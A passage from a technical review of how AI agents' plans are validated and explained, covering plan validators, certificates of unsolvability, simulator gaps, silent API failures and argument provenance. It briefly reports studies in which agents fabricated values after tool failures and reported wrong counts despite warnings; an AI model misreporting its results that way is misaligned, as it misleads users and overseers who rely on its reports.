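| Is this the cheapest plan? | The plan's own steps, and so its cost | Compute the lowest possible cost, or prove that no cheaper plan exists |
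| Why did the model prefer it? | Nothing | Edit the prompt and run the model repeatedly, as Karvonen and colleagues did |

Checking an alternative plan takes only another validation run, but showing that no shorter plan exists can be much harder, because the claim covers every possible plan. For the contract, a short argument shows that no plan can have fewer than four steps. The goal requires the action *send*, which needs *have*, *dated* and *signed* to be true first. These three facts and *sent* are all false at the start, and each action makes only one fact true.

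Larger tasks usually need a planning program. Mantenoglou and colleagues use one to compute the shortest plan's length when they create each task. After a validator accepts a model's plan, their software compares that plan's length with the shortest length.

A similar comparison can explain a detour. The shortest plan for the red-ball task has 14 actions, but it would have four without the extra constraints. The agent goes through the purple and blue doors because it must leave the green one locked. The record of the 14-action plan would show that the green door stayed locked, but not that a shorter route would otherwise have been possible. To explain the detour, a system would have to drop the constraint on the green door and find the shortest plan again.

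### VAL's failure reports and repair advice

Howey, Long and Fox built VAL in the early 2000s for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). They later adapted it for people who write plans by hand and need help finding mistakes.

In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. A more detailed mode lists the actions that failed, but Howey and colleagues found this of limited use because it doesn't explain why a precondition was false. Their example is a factory machine with a long and complicated precondition that fails only because nobody has switched the machine on. VAL can therefore also produce repair advice, which it can include in a formatted report with a step-by-step account of the validation, a chart of when each action runs and graphs of changing quantities.

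The advice comes from a set of rules that VAL applies to the failed precondition and the state at that point. If a required fact is missing, the advice is to make it true. If a precondition requires several facts together, VAL lists every missing one, and all of them have to become true. If it offers alternatives, at least one has to become true. For the rejected contract plan, *send* requires *have*, *dated*, *signed* and *address*, and the state is {address, have, dated}. The advice is therefore:

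`set signed to true`

This is correct, but it omits why *signed* is false. A system can find the reason by searching backward through the record for the last action that deleted the missing fact. Here, that action is *date*. If no action deleted the fact, it was never true. The user needs to know which case applies, because "you forgot to sign" and "dating the contract voided your signature" call for different repairs.

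The advice doesn't specify which action would supply the fact, or what else that action might disturb. Howey and colleagues point out that working this out can be as hard as planning from scratch. If only one action could supply the fact, their repair tool makes the change itself. Only *sign* adds *signed*, so the obvious repair is to insert another *sign* before *send*. The result is the valid five-step plan with a useless first signature. Moving *date* would have been better, but the advice doesn't indicate this.

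VAL can also check quantities that change continuously, where a failure may not come from any single action. Howey and colleagues used it in planning operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander. In one example, a battery charges from solar power while several activities drain it, and its charge must never fall below a minimum. VAL reports the periods when the charge is too low. A list of true and false facts could not explain this failure well, because the activities drain the battery together and each might be harmless on its own. The graph of the charge over time probably explains it better.

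### Checking the validator

All of these explanations rely on the validator's code, and VAL's code has contained errors. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL could confuse two different facts. If an action required P to hold between objects OA and OB, VAL would accept a state in which P instead held between O and AOB, because the two facts look the same without spaces. The researchers used this error to construct invalid plans that VAL passed, so that version of VAL was unsound.

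VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans containing an action with no preconditions, such as *fetch* in the contract example, and it crashed on 111 competition problems. The competition problems did not expose the confusion between facts, even though people had used them to test planning software for years. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the errors to the tools' maintainers.

Their solution was a validator with a mathematical proof of its correctness. They wrote a short definition of a valid plan in the proof checker Isabelle/HOL. The definition takes about 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL, so people can read it and judge whether it is right. They then wrote an efficient validator and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the definition does. It was much faster than INVAL, an earlier validator written for clarity, and comparable in speed to VAL. The proof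 doesn't cover the parser, which reads the input files, so a mistake there could still cause the validator to check the wrong problem.

Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, did the same for plans whose actions take time. The validator has to test some conditions throughout an action as well as at its start and end. In one example, a lift's door must stay closed for the whole journey. The validator also has to check that simultaneous actions don't interfere with each other. It gave the same result as VAL on every plan tested, and although it was always slower, it never took more than a second. It also uses exact fractions for times, whereas VAL needs a tolerance setting and can reject valid plans if the tolerance is too large.

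The formally verified validator built by Abdulaziz and Lammich is less useful for explanations than VAL. When an action's precondition fails, it reports only that the precondition is not satisfied, while VAL's advice lists the missing facts. The main theorem about the verified validator also covers only whether it accepts the plan, not the text of its error messages. A cautious system could take the verdict from the verified validator and the details of each step from VAL or a similar program. If the two verdicts differed, the system should withhold the explanation from the user until someone had found the cause.

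### The smallest set of constraints that conflict

Looking back through the record explains a failure when there is a specific plan to run. A more general method treats the plan and the rules as a list of logical constraints and finds out which of them conflict. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a set of constraints that cannot all hold, although they could if any one of them were removed. The rejected contract plan contains this one:

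| | Constraint | In symbols | Comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *date* happens at step 3 | `date₃` | the plan |
| 2 | *send* happens at step 4 | `send₄` | the plan |
| 3 | if *date* happens at step 3, *signed* is false afterwards | `date₃ → ¬signed₃` | a delete effect |
| 4 | if *send* happens at step 4, *signed* is true just before | `send₄ → signed₃` | a precondition |

Constraints 1 and 3 make *signed* false after step 3, while constraints 2 and 4 require it to be true. Removing any one of the four leaves the other three consistent. The set leaves out *fetch*, the address and even the earlier *sign* because none of them is needed to produce the contradiction. If another action came between *date* and *send*, the set would also need a frame axiom, a rule that *signed* stays false until something makes it true.

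One way to find such a set is to start with all the constraints and remove them one at a time. If the remaining constraints still conflict, the removed one stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in. Each removal requires a call to a solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints can hold together. This takes much more work than looking back through the record, which would give the same answer here. The logical method is more useful when there is no single plan to examine or when several rules combine to cause the problem.

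The result also depends on which constraints are "hard", meaning the analysis must keep them, and which are "soft", meaning it may remove them. If the two rules are hard, the conflict is between two steps of the plan, *date* at step 3 and *send* at step 4. This suits a user who trusts the rules and wants to know what is wrong with the plan. If the plan is hard, the conflict is between the delete effect and the precondition, which suits a developer who suspects an error in the rules. Vasileiou, Nguyen and colleagues use the method the second way to repair domain models in *Extracting Verified Action Theories from Informal Specifications via Explanation-Guided Refinement*.

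A plan can also contain several separate conflicts. If the address were missing too, the rules about *address* would form another minimal unsatisfiable subset. A system that reported only the conflict over the signature would leave the user to discover the missing address later.

The same logic can explain why a plan works. Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, start with a set of formulas, *KB*, that describes the planning problem, and a claim *φ* that follows from it. They define a support for *φ* as a subset of *KB* that is enough to prove *φ* and has no unnecessary members. The connection to conflicts comes from a basic fact of logic:

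`KB proves φ exactly when KB and "not φ" cannot both hold`

To find a support, the system therefore adds "not *φ*" to the formulas, finds a minimal unsatisfiable subset that includes it, and then removes "not *φ*" from that subset. For the valid contract plan, let *φ* be the claim that *signed* is true before step 4. One support consists of two formulas: *sign* happens at step 3, and *sign* makes *signed* true. This is the causal link from *sign* to *send*. The slightly longer support for *have* before step 4 includes the occurrence of *fetch* at step 1, the effect of *fetch*, and the frame axioms that keep *have* true from then on.

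Vasileiou and colleagues also consider what the user already knows. Their method, model reconciliation, compares the system's formulas with an estimate of the user's and looks for the support that requires the fewest additions to the user's knowledge. Someone who understands office work but doesn't know that dating a contract voids its signature would need to hear only that rule. This can make an explanation much shorter, but if the estimate is wrong, the explanation may leave out what the user was missing. A later paper, *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2022), extends the approach to hybrid problems, which include continuous change.

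Finding the shortest support is also harder than finding one with no unnecessary members. Deciding whether a support of a given size exists belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. A system that must answer quickly may have to settle for a support that has no unnecessary members but isn't the shortest.

### When the request itself is impossible

The cases so far involved faulty plans, but sometimes no plan can satisfy the request. A loop that keeps rejecting candidates cannot explain this. A solver can, if the system has written the request as constraints. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a travel planner that works this way.

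A language model first turns the user's request into a list of steps and then into code for Z3, a solver that handles logic and arithmetic. If the constraints can all hold at once, Z3 returns a plan. If they can't, it returns an "unsatisfiable core", a set of constraints that conflict. By default, Z3 doesn't guarantee that the core is minimal, so it may include constraints that play no part in the conflict.

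In one example, the core pointed to the first flight of the trip. The language model looked up flights and found none between St. Petersburg and Rockford. It then searched for other destinations and suggested one. The user can accept a suggestion, reject it or state a preference. The model revises the code after each accepted change, and Z3 checks it again.

Hao and colleagues tested this on 39 impossible requests for international trips over Christmas 2023. The causes were budgets that were too small and a lack of suitable non-stop flights, airlines or attractions. Only 12 requests had a single cause, and one had all four. The team also altered 12 requests from TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips within the United States, to make them impossible. Simulated users responded to the suggestions. One accepted everything, and each of the others refused to change one thing, such as the budget.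 A trial succeeded if the system found a workable plan within ten rounds. The table gives the average success rates, with GPT-4 as the language model:

| Version of the system | Christmas trips (39) | Altered TravelPlanner trips (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Model doesn't see which constraints conflict | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| Users can only agree or disagree | 70.8% | 70.9% |
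| No solver | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| Full system, 20 rounds | 81.6% | 91.7% |

Showing the model the conflict raised success by about 15 percentage points on the Christmas trips and by 5 points, or three more successes in 60 trials, on the altered TravelPlanner trips. For users who refused to change their budget, the system did slightly better without this information in both sets. The solver appears to matter far more, but that comparison isn't entirely fair because the version without a solver had to make all its suggestions in one round, while the full system had ten.

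These results show that the conflicting constraints help a language model repair a request. The experiment did not measure whether people understood why their trip was impossible, or whether the model's explanation of the conflict matched the core. A verifier-grounded explanation can cite the core, but the suggestion to visit a different city comes from the model. Z3 tests whether the revised trip works only after the user accepts that suggestion.

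The core is also only as accurate as the code the model wrote. If the user asked for a non-stop flight "if possible" and the model made it a requirement, Z3 could correctly find a conflict in a request the user never made. The best version of the system produced a correct plan for about 93% of TravelPlanner's ordinary requests, all of which have a solution. Some failures came from the time limit. Z3 had 30 minutes per request and ran out of time on 1.3% of the 1,180 requests. The system should therefore tell a user who gets no plan whether the solver found a conflict or ran out of time.

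### Proving that no plan exists

A trip has a fixed number of days, so one set of constraints can cover every possible itinerary. Most planning tasks have no such limit. A solver can show that no ten-step plan works, but an eleven-step plan might. A system can justify calling a task impossible only with an argument that covers plans of every length.

Planning researchers have developed certificates for this purpose, which a separate program can check. Nicodemus (2026), in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, describes the simplest kind, called an inductive certificate. It is a set of states with three properties:

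- It contains the starting state.
- It contains no state in which the goal holds.
- No action leads from a state inside the set to one outside it.

If such a set exists, the agent can never leave it and so never reach the goal. Nicodemus illustrates unsolvable tasks with Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a grid to let a red car out. In one starting position, another car will block the red car's path whatever the player does.

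For the contract, suppose the client's address is not on file. The certificate can be the set of all states in which both *address* and *sent* are false. This set contains the starting state but no goal state. *Fetch*, *date* and *sign* add neither fact. *Send* would add *sent*, but it needs *address*, so the agent can't use it in any of these states. The task is therefore impossible, however many steps the agent takes. The set has eight states, but the checker can use the description "*address* and *sent* are both false" instead of listing them.

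This certificate also makes a good explanation. Sending the contract requires an address, and no action can supply one. Sending it is impossible only under the domain model. A person could phone the client for the address, and the user may think of this after reading that no available action supplies one.

Every unsolvable task has an inductive certificate, since the set of all states the agent can reach always serves as one. But this set may be enormous and have no short description. Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert therefore also developed a proof system that builds the argument in stages. It shows that certain states are "dead", meaning that no valid plan passes through them, and uses these to show that others are dead too. If the starting state is dead, the task has no solution. Such a proof may pass a checker and still be far too long for a person to read, so a system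 would have to choose which parts to show.

Certificate checkers can contain errors too. While writing a formally verified checker for this proof system in the language Lean, Nicodemus found a serious error in Helve, the existing C++ checker. Helve was supposed to test whether one set of actions was contained in another, but at one point it compared the second set with itself, so the test always passed. Nicodemus showed how this error could be used to "prove" that a solvable task had no solution. The Lean checker is unfinished because it can't yet read the formats that certificates use to describe sets of states. According to Nicodemus, *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) covers tasks whose actions take time. It translates each task into a form that a model checker can handle and uses an existing verified program to check the result, but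 it can't certify the output of existing planning programs.

Certificates of this kind can also help show that a plan is optimal, meaning that no other plan has a lower cost. For a plan with a cost of 4, a validator checks the plan, and the system then restricts the task to plans that cost less than 4 and certifies that the restricted task has no solution. The restricted task is only slightly longer to write down, but keeping track of costs can make the search exponentially larger. A system may therefore be able to show within a second that a plan works but have no practical way to show that it is optimal.

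## Checking against simulators, observations and live tools

A plan validator's result covers every execution that the domain model allows. In the contract example, each plan has only one execution because each action has one possible outcome. When actions have several possible outcomes, a model checker can cover all of them.

Many agents work in places that nobody has described in terms of preconditions and effects, such as kitchens, travel sites and company databases. The verifier is then often a simulator or the live system itself. These also leave a record, but its entries rest on different evidence, so an explanation has to word them differently:

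| Verifier | What a passed check shows | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Plan validator or model checker | The fact holds in every execution that the domain model allows | "*signed* would hold before *send* under the model" |
| Simulator | The fact held in the runs someone tried | "*sent* held in 50 of 50 simulated runs" |
| Live tool or sensor | One system gave this answer to one request at one time | "The client database reported this address at 10:02" |

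None of these checks is the strongest in every respect. A validator can prove that a plan works for an out-of-date address, while the database's answer at 10:02 at least comes from the real office.

### Running the plan in a simulator

*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) turns a robot's map of its surroundings into a simulation. A language model proposes a plan, the simulated robot tries it, and the model revises the plan using the results. As in SAGE, each skill has fixed preconditions, and the simulator returns an error message if one isn't met.

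A plan can run without errors and still fail to do the task, so the system also compares the scene before and after the run. It passes the differences to a second language model, called the judge, which labels the plan correct, incorrect or unsafe and gives a reason. If the task is "prep the veggies", the judge must infer that both vegetables should end up sliced. Across three GPT-5 models, feedback from the system improved plan success by about 39% on average.

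The record mixes several kinds of evidence. The error messages come from fixed rules and the before-and-after comparison comes from the simulated run, but the judge's verdict comes from a language model. When the system built the simulation, a language model also determined which objects the robot could slice, open or pick up. An explanation can therefore report that the onion ended up sliced in the simulation, but that doesn't show that a real robot could slice it.

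The number of runs matters too. If a plan fails with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of *n* successes in a row is `(1 − p)^n`. A plan that fails 5.8% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all of 50 runs. After 50 successes, an explanation can therefore accurately say that the plan "held in 50 of 50 simulated runs", but not that it "always works". The runs also have to differ in relevant ways, because repeating an identical run in a deterministic simulator adds no evidence.

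Some simulators are learned models. *Verify2Act* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts how a scene of blocks will look after each step. It was trained on data from a simulation with no moving robot arm, in which blocks went directly to their new positions with a little placement error. Passing a check therefore means that the network predicted the right outcome, but it is poor evidence that the arm can reach the block. Language models can also act as simulators. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests them against executable environments and cautions that good results there need separate validation before anyone relies on them where the rules are implicit. For both kinds of simulator, "the model predicted" is more accurate than "happened in simulation".

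### When the simulator and the world disagree

In *RESET*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far success in simulation carries over to real robots. Their system reconstructs the scene in a physics simulator from one real demonstration of a task. A coding agent then writes a control program and improves it through practice in the simulator. The team froze each program and ran it both in simulation and on real robots. The eight tasks included stacking cups and opening a drawer.

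| Robot | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| xTrainer, which gave the demonstrations | 97% | 91% (73 of 80) |
| Dual-arm Franka | 96% | 95% (76 of 80) |
| ARX LIFT2 | 80% | 76% (61 of 80) |
| Unitree G1, on four of the tasks | 84% | 33% (13 of 40) |

The G1 is a humanoid whose controller shifts its body whenever its arms move, but the simulation held the lower body still. The 84% figure was accurate for the simulated runs but a very poor predictor of the real robot's performance. For xTrainer and LIFT2, the team also recreated the object layout of each real trial in the simulator and found the same outcome in 95% and 90% of trials, respectively. A system explaining a plan for either of those robots could cite these figures, but they do not apply to the G1.

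An error in the simulator can also hide a fault in the program. When Sun and colleagues deliberately set the simulated table 2 cm too low, the first cup-stacking program happened to release the cups at the right height and succeeded in 98% of practice runs, so the coding agent found nothing to fix. With the table at the correct height, the resulting programs succeeded only 18% to 20% of the time, compared with 96% for a program developed at that height.

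As a safeguard, the team replays the demonstration in the simulator and compares the objects' movements and outlines with those in the original. This flagged 13 of the 16 geometric errors that broke a skill, including every lowered table. It can't detect a wrong mass or friction, so the team trains the programs with a range of values for both.

The success criterion can also be wrong. In a task about lifting a carton onto a box, a program that knocked the carton flat got a perfect score under the criterion "carton on box". The same program scored zero under a criterion taken from the demonstration, which required the carton to be upright. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) sorts mismatches by whether they affect what the agent observes, the actions it can take, how those actions change the world, or how the environment scores the result. The carton example is a mismatch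 in scoring, and the G1's shifting body is a mismatch in how actions change the world.

If some real trials are available, they can correct the simulator's average. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a robot in *n* situations both in reality and in simulation, and in *N* more in simulation only. If *Y* is the real result and *f* the simulated one, a simple version of their estimate is

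`average of (Y − f) over the n pairs + average of f over the N extra runs`

If the extra runs succeed 90% of the time, and the robot in the paired trials succeeds 10 percentage points less often in reality than in simulation, the estimate is 80%. The method also gives a confidence interval. In the team's experiments, it reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20% to 25%. It estimates how often a robot succeeds across many situations, not whether a particular plan will work.

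Software agents have the same problem with mock services. *ClawsBench* (2026) tests office agents on mock versions of services such as Google Calendar and Google Docs, and compares the mocks with responses recorded from real accounts. It documents 65 surprising behaviours of the real services and leaves two known differences between the mocks and the real services unfixed. If the contract agent practises on a mock mail service, its record shows that the mock accepted the message, not that the client received it.

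### What a live tool reports

Querying the real system avoids a mismatched simulator, but the answer can still be wrong. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but slightly mistaken requests to 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query databases. Eleven of them responded to at least one mistake with a success code and a wrong or incomplete result. Some ignored a misnamed filter and counted everything, which inflated counts by up to 691 times. In such a case, "the database reported 400 signed contracts" would be true even though the actual number of signed contracts could be far lower.

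Extra queries can expose this kind of failure. For example, the counts of signed and unsigned contracts must add up to the total. If the API ignores the filter, both queries return the total of 400, and the sum is 800. Dip and colleagues built this test into the software that runs an agent's tool calls. Across seven models with downloadable weights, agents gave wrong counts in 74.0% of the tasks with a silent failure. Warning the agents about the failed test left 70.1% wrong, because they usually reported the count anyway. When the software withheld the count, only 1.7% were wrong, mostly because the agents answered that they couldn't determine it.

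Agents detect explicit errors much more reliably than silent ones. The six models tested in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) recognised a problem 91.3% of the time when a tool reported an error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the proper format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none. It therefore seems unwise to let the language model decide whether a failed check belongs in the explanation.

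A correct answer can also go out of date. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) defines an observation as stale if it is still in the agent's context but reading the same source again would return something different. In the paper's example, an agent reads that free shipping starts at 100. The threshold then drops to 50, and the agent wrongly tells a customer that an order of 60 doesn't qualify. The team tested three models on 40 questions about files that changed after the agent had read them. The models answered between 15 and 24 correctly when the outdated text stayed in context, and all 40 when software tracked the changes and replaced or removed the old text. The explanation, as well as the log, should therefore include the time of the lookup. Someone who reads on Friday that the address came from a Monday lookup can decide whether to check it again.

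### Keeping observations apart from predictions

An agent can't look up every fact it needs, because each query takes time and some change the world, as when a robot opens a cupboard to see what is inside. A model can quickly predict the missing facts, but the system may then treat a guess as an observation. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) keeps predictions and observations in two separate stores to address this.

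The grounded store holds facts from the initial observation and from later interaction with the environment. The belief store holds a model's predictions, each with an estimate of its uncertainty. A fact that is in neither store is unknown, whereas a classical planner would treat it as false. The system, Active Epistemic Control (AEC), works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several candidate plans and lists the preconditions of each.
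2. The system picks a precondition that neither store settles. A predictive model estimates whether it is true, using only grounded facts, so that one guess can't support another.
3. If the estimate is close to 50–50 or very uncertain, the system queries the environment and puts the answer in the grounded store. Otherwise it puts the prediction in the belief store.
4. The system drops every candidate plan that needs the opposite answer, and returns to step 2 until it has settled every precondition or used up its queries.
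5. A verifier tests the best remaining plan against the grounded store alone. Every precondition must be in that store or follow from it by fixed rules, and the plan's effects must lead to the goal. The system commits to the plan only if it passes.

A prediction can therefore eliminate a plan but never approve one, so a bad prediction may make the system throw away a good plan. The system also stops planning to query a precondition once it has predicted it. A plan that needs that fact then fails at step 5 unless another query happens to reveal the fact or a rule derives it.

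This separation helps with explanations. The statement "The microwave was open when the agent checked" can cite the grounded store. If the system dropped another plan based only on a prediction, the explanation should present it as a prediction: "The system predicted that the apple was not in the fridge."

Qu also proves a lower bound on the chance that a plan the system commits to is feasible:

`Pr(feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ ε(p)`

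Here ε(*p*) is the largest possible chance that the grounded value of fact *p* is wrong, and the sum runs over every fact the system grounded after the start. Suppose the contract agent checks whether the contract is in the document store, whether the client's address is on file and whether the mail account can send. If each answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, the plan is feasible with probability at least 1 − (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02) = 0.94. The bound holds even if the errors aren't independent, because it allows for the worst case, in which no two of them happen together.

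The 94% rests on these assumptions:

- The verifier reads only the grounded store.
- The verifier is sound, so a plan that passes is feasible if all the grounded facts are correct. In practice this also requires a complete list of preconditions, which a language model wrote. If the model forgot that *send* needs *signed*, the verifier would not test it.
- The 2% limit is right for each query. For an API that ignores a misnamed filter every time, it would be far too low.
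- The facts from the initial observation are all correct.

The theorem also doesn't account for facts that change after the system commits to the plan. And the bound weakens quickly as facts accumulate, even facts the plan doesn't use. If the three queries revealed ten more facts, each with the same 2% limit, the bound would fall to 74%. At 50 facts in total, it would reach zero.

Qu tested AEC on the 134 test tasks of ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent might have to cool an apple and put it in the microwave. AEC's reported success rate, averaged over six task categories, was 98.7%, compared with 98.3% for WALL-E 2.0, an earlier agent that learns rules from its failures. The difference is smaller than the effect of one task in 134, so the two are effectively tied. AEC started at 88% and reached about 98% only after three or four rounds of learning from failed attempts.

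The ablation, in which Qu removed parts of the system, is more informative. Without the verifier, the failure rate rose from 2% to 9% and the average number of replanning rounds rose from 3 to 6. Without the rule for choosing between queries and predictions, the failure rate was 4% and the average was 5 rounds. These results support the decision to commit only on grounded facts. Qu also claims in the abstract that the system needs fewer replanning rounds than other strong agents, but the paper has no table comparing them.

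The claim about ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, also needs care. The abstract presents results from it, but the description of the experiments lists it as "planned", with results to come in the final version. A later section gives scores of 61.36 on familiar tasks and 58.62 on unfamiliar ones, against 60.12 and 54.75 for the best earlier agent listed. Because the paper is inconsistent about whether the experiment was finished, these scores are best treated as provisional.

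### Tracing every argument to its source

AEC's stores record where a fact came from. An agent that calls tools also needs a record of the source of each value it passes to them, because a well-formed call can contain an address the model made up. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such record-keeping, calls this "argument provenance" and recommends linking sources, arguments, outputs and later uses in one chain.

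In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) present CGAP, a system that compiles the catalogue of available tools into a PDDL model by fixed rules. A tool's required inputs become preconditions and its outputs become add effects. A language model turns the user's request into one goal for each result the user wants, and a search program finds the shortest plan.

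In the team's example, the user wants forecasts for Paris and Nice next Monday, and for Nice again on Tuesday. The cities' coordinates are unknown until the agent looks them up, so the planning model tracks only whether a latitude is available, not which city it belongs to. One city lookup therefore seems to be enough for all three forecasts, and the plan has five actions, consisting of a city lookup, a date lookup and three forecasts. During execution, a language model detects that the coordinates for Nice are missing and proposes another lookup. The software accepts the proposal only if the rest of the plan remains valid. This lookup and a second date lookup, for Tuesday, bring the total from five planned actions to seven calls.

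The language model points to a source for each argument value instead of writing the value. The source is either a passage in the user's messages or a field in an earlier tool response, and the software copies or converts the value from there. The only exceptions are defaults that the application has set. For the contract, the record could show that the address in the *send* call came from the "email" field of a particular database response, and an explanation can quote that link directly.

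After a tool call that should deliver a requested result, the software checks that the call succeeded, used the right tool and had valid sources. A language model then compares the call with the request and answers "supported", "contradicted" or "unknown". Only a "supported" answer produces an accepted completion record. Each call can complete only one requested result, so three forecasts need three calls.

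CGAP also returns different results when its search examines every reachable state without reaching the goal (NOPLAN) and when it uses up its budget of 2,048 states (LIMIT). The system can tell the user "these tools can't do this" only after NOPLAN, and even then the claim applies only to the compiled catalogue. If one tool returns `lat`, another requires `latitude` and nobody has recorded that they are the same, the search can report NOPLAN for a job the real tools could do. After LIMIT, as after a solver's timeout, a plan may still exist. With the smallest of the three language models tested, 11% of turns ended in NOPLAN or LIMIT, but Shrestha and colleagues did not measure how often each occurred.

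They compared CGAP with a plain agent that calls tools in a loop. The table gives the scores in percent, with the plain agent first and CGAP second:

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox (phone-style tools) | 52.3 → 81.2 | 58.6 → 83.1 | 72.4 → 86.3 |
| ComplexFuncBench (travel), success | 47.6 → 58.0 | 53.2 → 64.0 | 60.8 → 66.0 |
| ComplexFuncBench, correct calls | 66.0 → 74.9 | 72.2 → 81.3 | 81.9 → 87.0 |
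| BFCL multi-turn (long conversations) | 34.0 → 52.0 | 48.0 → 62.0 | 56.5 → 62.5 |
| τ²-bench retail (shop orders) | 47.4 → 61.4 | 33.3 → 44.7 | 64.9 → 73.7 |

The gains are statistically clear in all 15 comparisons, though smallest for GPT-5 mini, the strongest model. On ToolSandbox, CGAP also had hand-written rules, such as the rule that sending a message requires cellular service. A plain agent that received the same rules as text reached 58.4% with gpt-oss-20b, so the rules alone don't explain the gain. With that model, CGAP used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the plain agent, but a plain agent that used a similar number to check its own work gained only 3 to 6 points.

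Most of the improvement comes from parts of the system that matter less for explanations. With gpt-oss-20b, removing the source requirement lowered scores by 3.6 to 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically clear on three of the four benchmarks. Removing the model-based completion check lowered them by 1.6 to 2.7 points, a drop that was statistically clear only on ToolSandbox. Having a language model write the plan instead of the search program lowered scores by up to 16.8 points. But benchmark scores measure whether the task succeeded, not whether someone could trace a value afterwards, so they are a poor test of how useful provenance is to a reader.

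### What CGAP's guarantees leave out

Shrestha and colleagues prove that, whatever the language models propose, every action's preconditions hold in the system's recorded state when the system calls it, every argument has a permitted origin, and every completed result has its own accepted record. These guarantees concern bookkeeping, and the team states what they don't cover.

An agent can cite a real source that is the wrong one. If two clients have similar names, it might cite the email field of the wrong client's record. The citation would match the record, and the plan would remain valid because the planning model tracks only that some address is available. The completion check might catch the mistake, but only after the contract has gone to the wrong person. For actions that can't be undone, it would be safer to show the user the address and its source before sending.

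The completion check can also be wrong, because a language model makes the final judgment. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested seven models as judges of tool arguments. All seven accepted correct values much less often when the source wasn't directly visible, as with a vehicle ID from an earlier tool response. When the input included the expected value and the reason for it, judges accepted values they had previously rejected. CGAP shows its judge the sources, which should help, but Shrestha and colleagues have not measured how often their check errs. An explanation should therefore present "the forecast matches your request" as a model's judgment and "the forecast call used these coordinates" as a recorded fact.

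The last gap is in CGAP's final reply to the user, which a language model writes from the completion records and the list of unfinished work. CGAP instructs the model not to present planned actions as completed or invent results, but the software checks only the reply's format. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases. Adding one sentence to their instructions about how to report a failure cut this roughly tenfold. Even with such instructions, CGAP could correctly record that the contract went to the client's old address but report to the user that it went to the new one.

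## Putting verified facts into words without adding unverified ones

An explanation can be false even when the record behind it is correct, because a system can introduce errors when it turns the entries into sentences. CGAP, for example, has a language model write the final reply and checks only its format. The table shows four ways to turn entries into sentences and what each might produce from "*signed* true before *send*", the fifth of the seven checks on the valid contract plan.

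| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | The entry and a sentence with blanks | "Before *send*, *signed* was true." | The fixed wording claims more than the entry shows |
| Copied names | The entry and a model that writes the words around the names | "Sending requires *signed*, which was true." | A correct name appears in the wrong role |
| Free text with citations | Numbered entries and a language model | "The contract carried a signature when it went out (entry 5)." | The cited entry doesn't support the sentence |
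| Free text, then a check | The entries, a language model and a checker | The same sentence, or a rejection | The checker misses a false claim |

### Templates and copied names

A program that fills in a template can't invent facts, but the template's writer may have included unverified ones. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses 48 templates to describe certificates from financial compliance workflows. Each certificate records why a property of the workflow holds or fails, for example by listing the states on a path from one stage to another. If there is no path, the certificate lists only the starting state. One template text for this case includes the claim that the execution "explores nearby states", although the certificate contains nothing about nearby states. Someone has to read the template to catch this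 kind of mistake, but correcting it once fixes every explanation that uses the template.

Templates also sound stiff, and each new kind of record needs new ones. For the contract, one template for preconditions and one for goals would cover all seven checks, so there is little reason to use a language model.

Copying allows more varied wording. In the network that Rodriguez and colleagues trained, the probability of each next word is a mixture:

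`P(word) = g × P(word from the vocabulary) + (1 − g) × P(word copied from the certificate)`

The network sets *g* separately for each word, close to 1 for ordinary English and close to 0 for the names of states, so the names are copied directly from the certificate. This nearly eliminates misspelled and invented names, but not false statements about real ones. Of the 42 explanations that failed the team's test, 20 put a correctly copied name in the wrong role, 14 left states out, and 8 misdescribed the certificate's structure. In a contract, a wrong-role error would be "dating requires *signed*", which is false even though both names are in the record.

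### Citations that lead to the right entry

A citation lets the reader look up the entry behind a sentence, but a real entry may come from the wrong run. Suppose the agent prepares contracts for two clients and signs only the first. An explanation of the second plan could cite "*signed* true before *send*" from the first plan's record, and both the citation and the record would look genuine.

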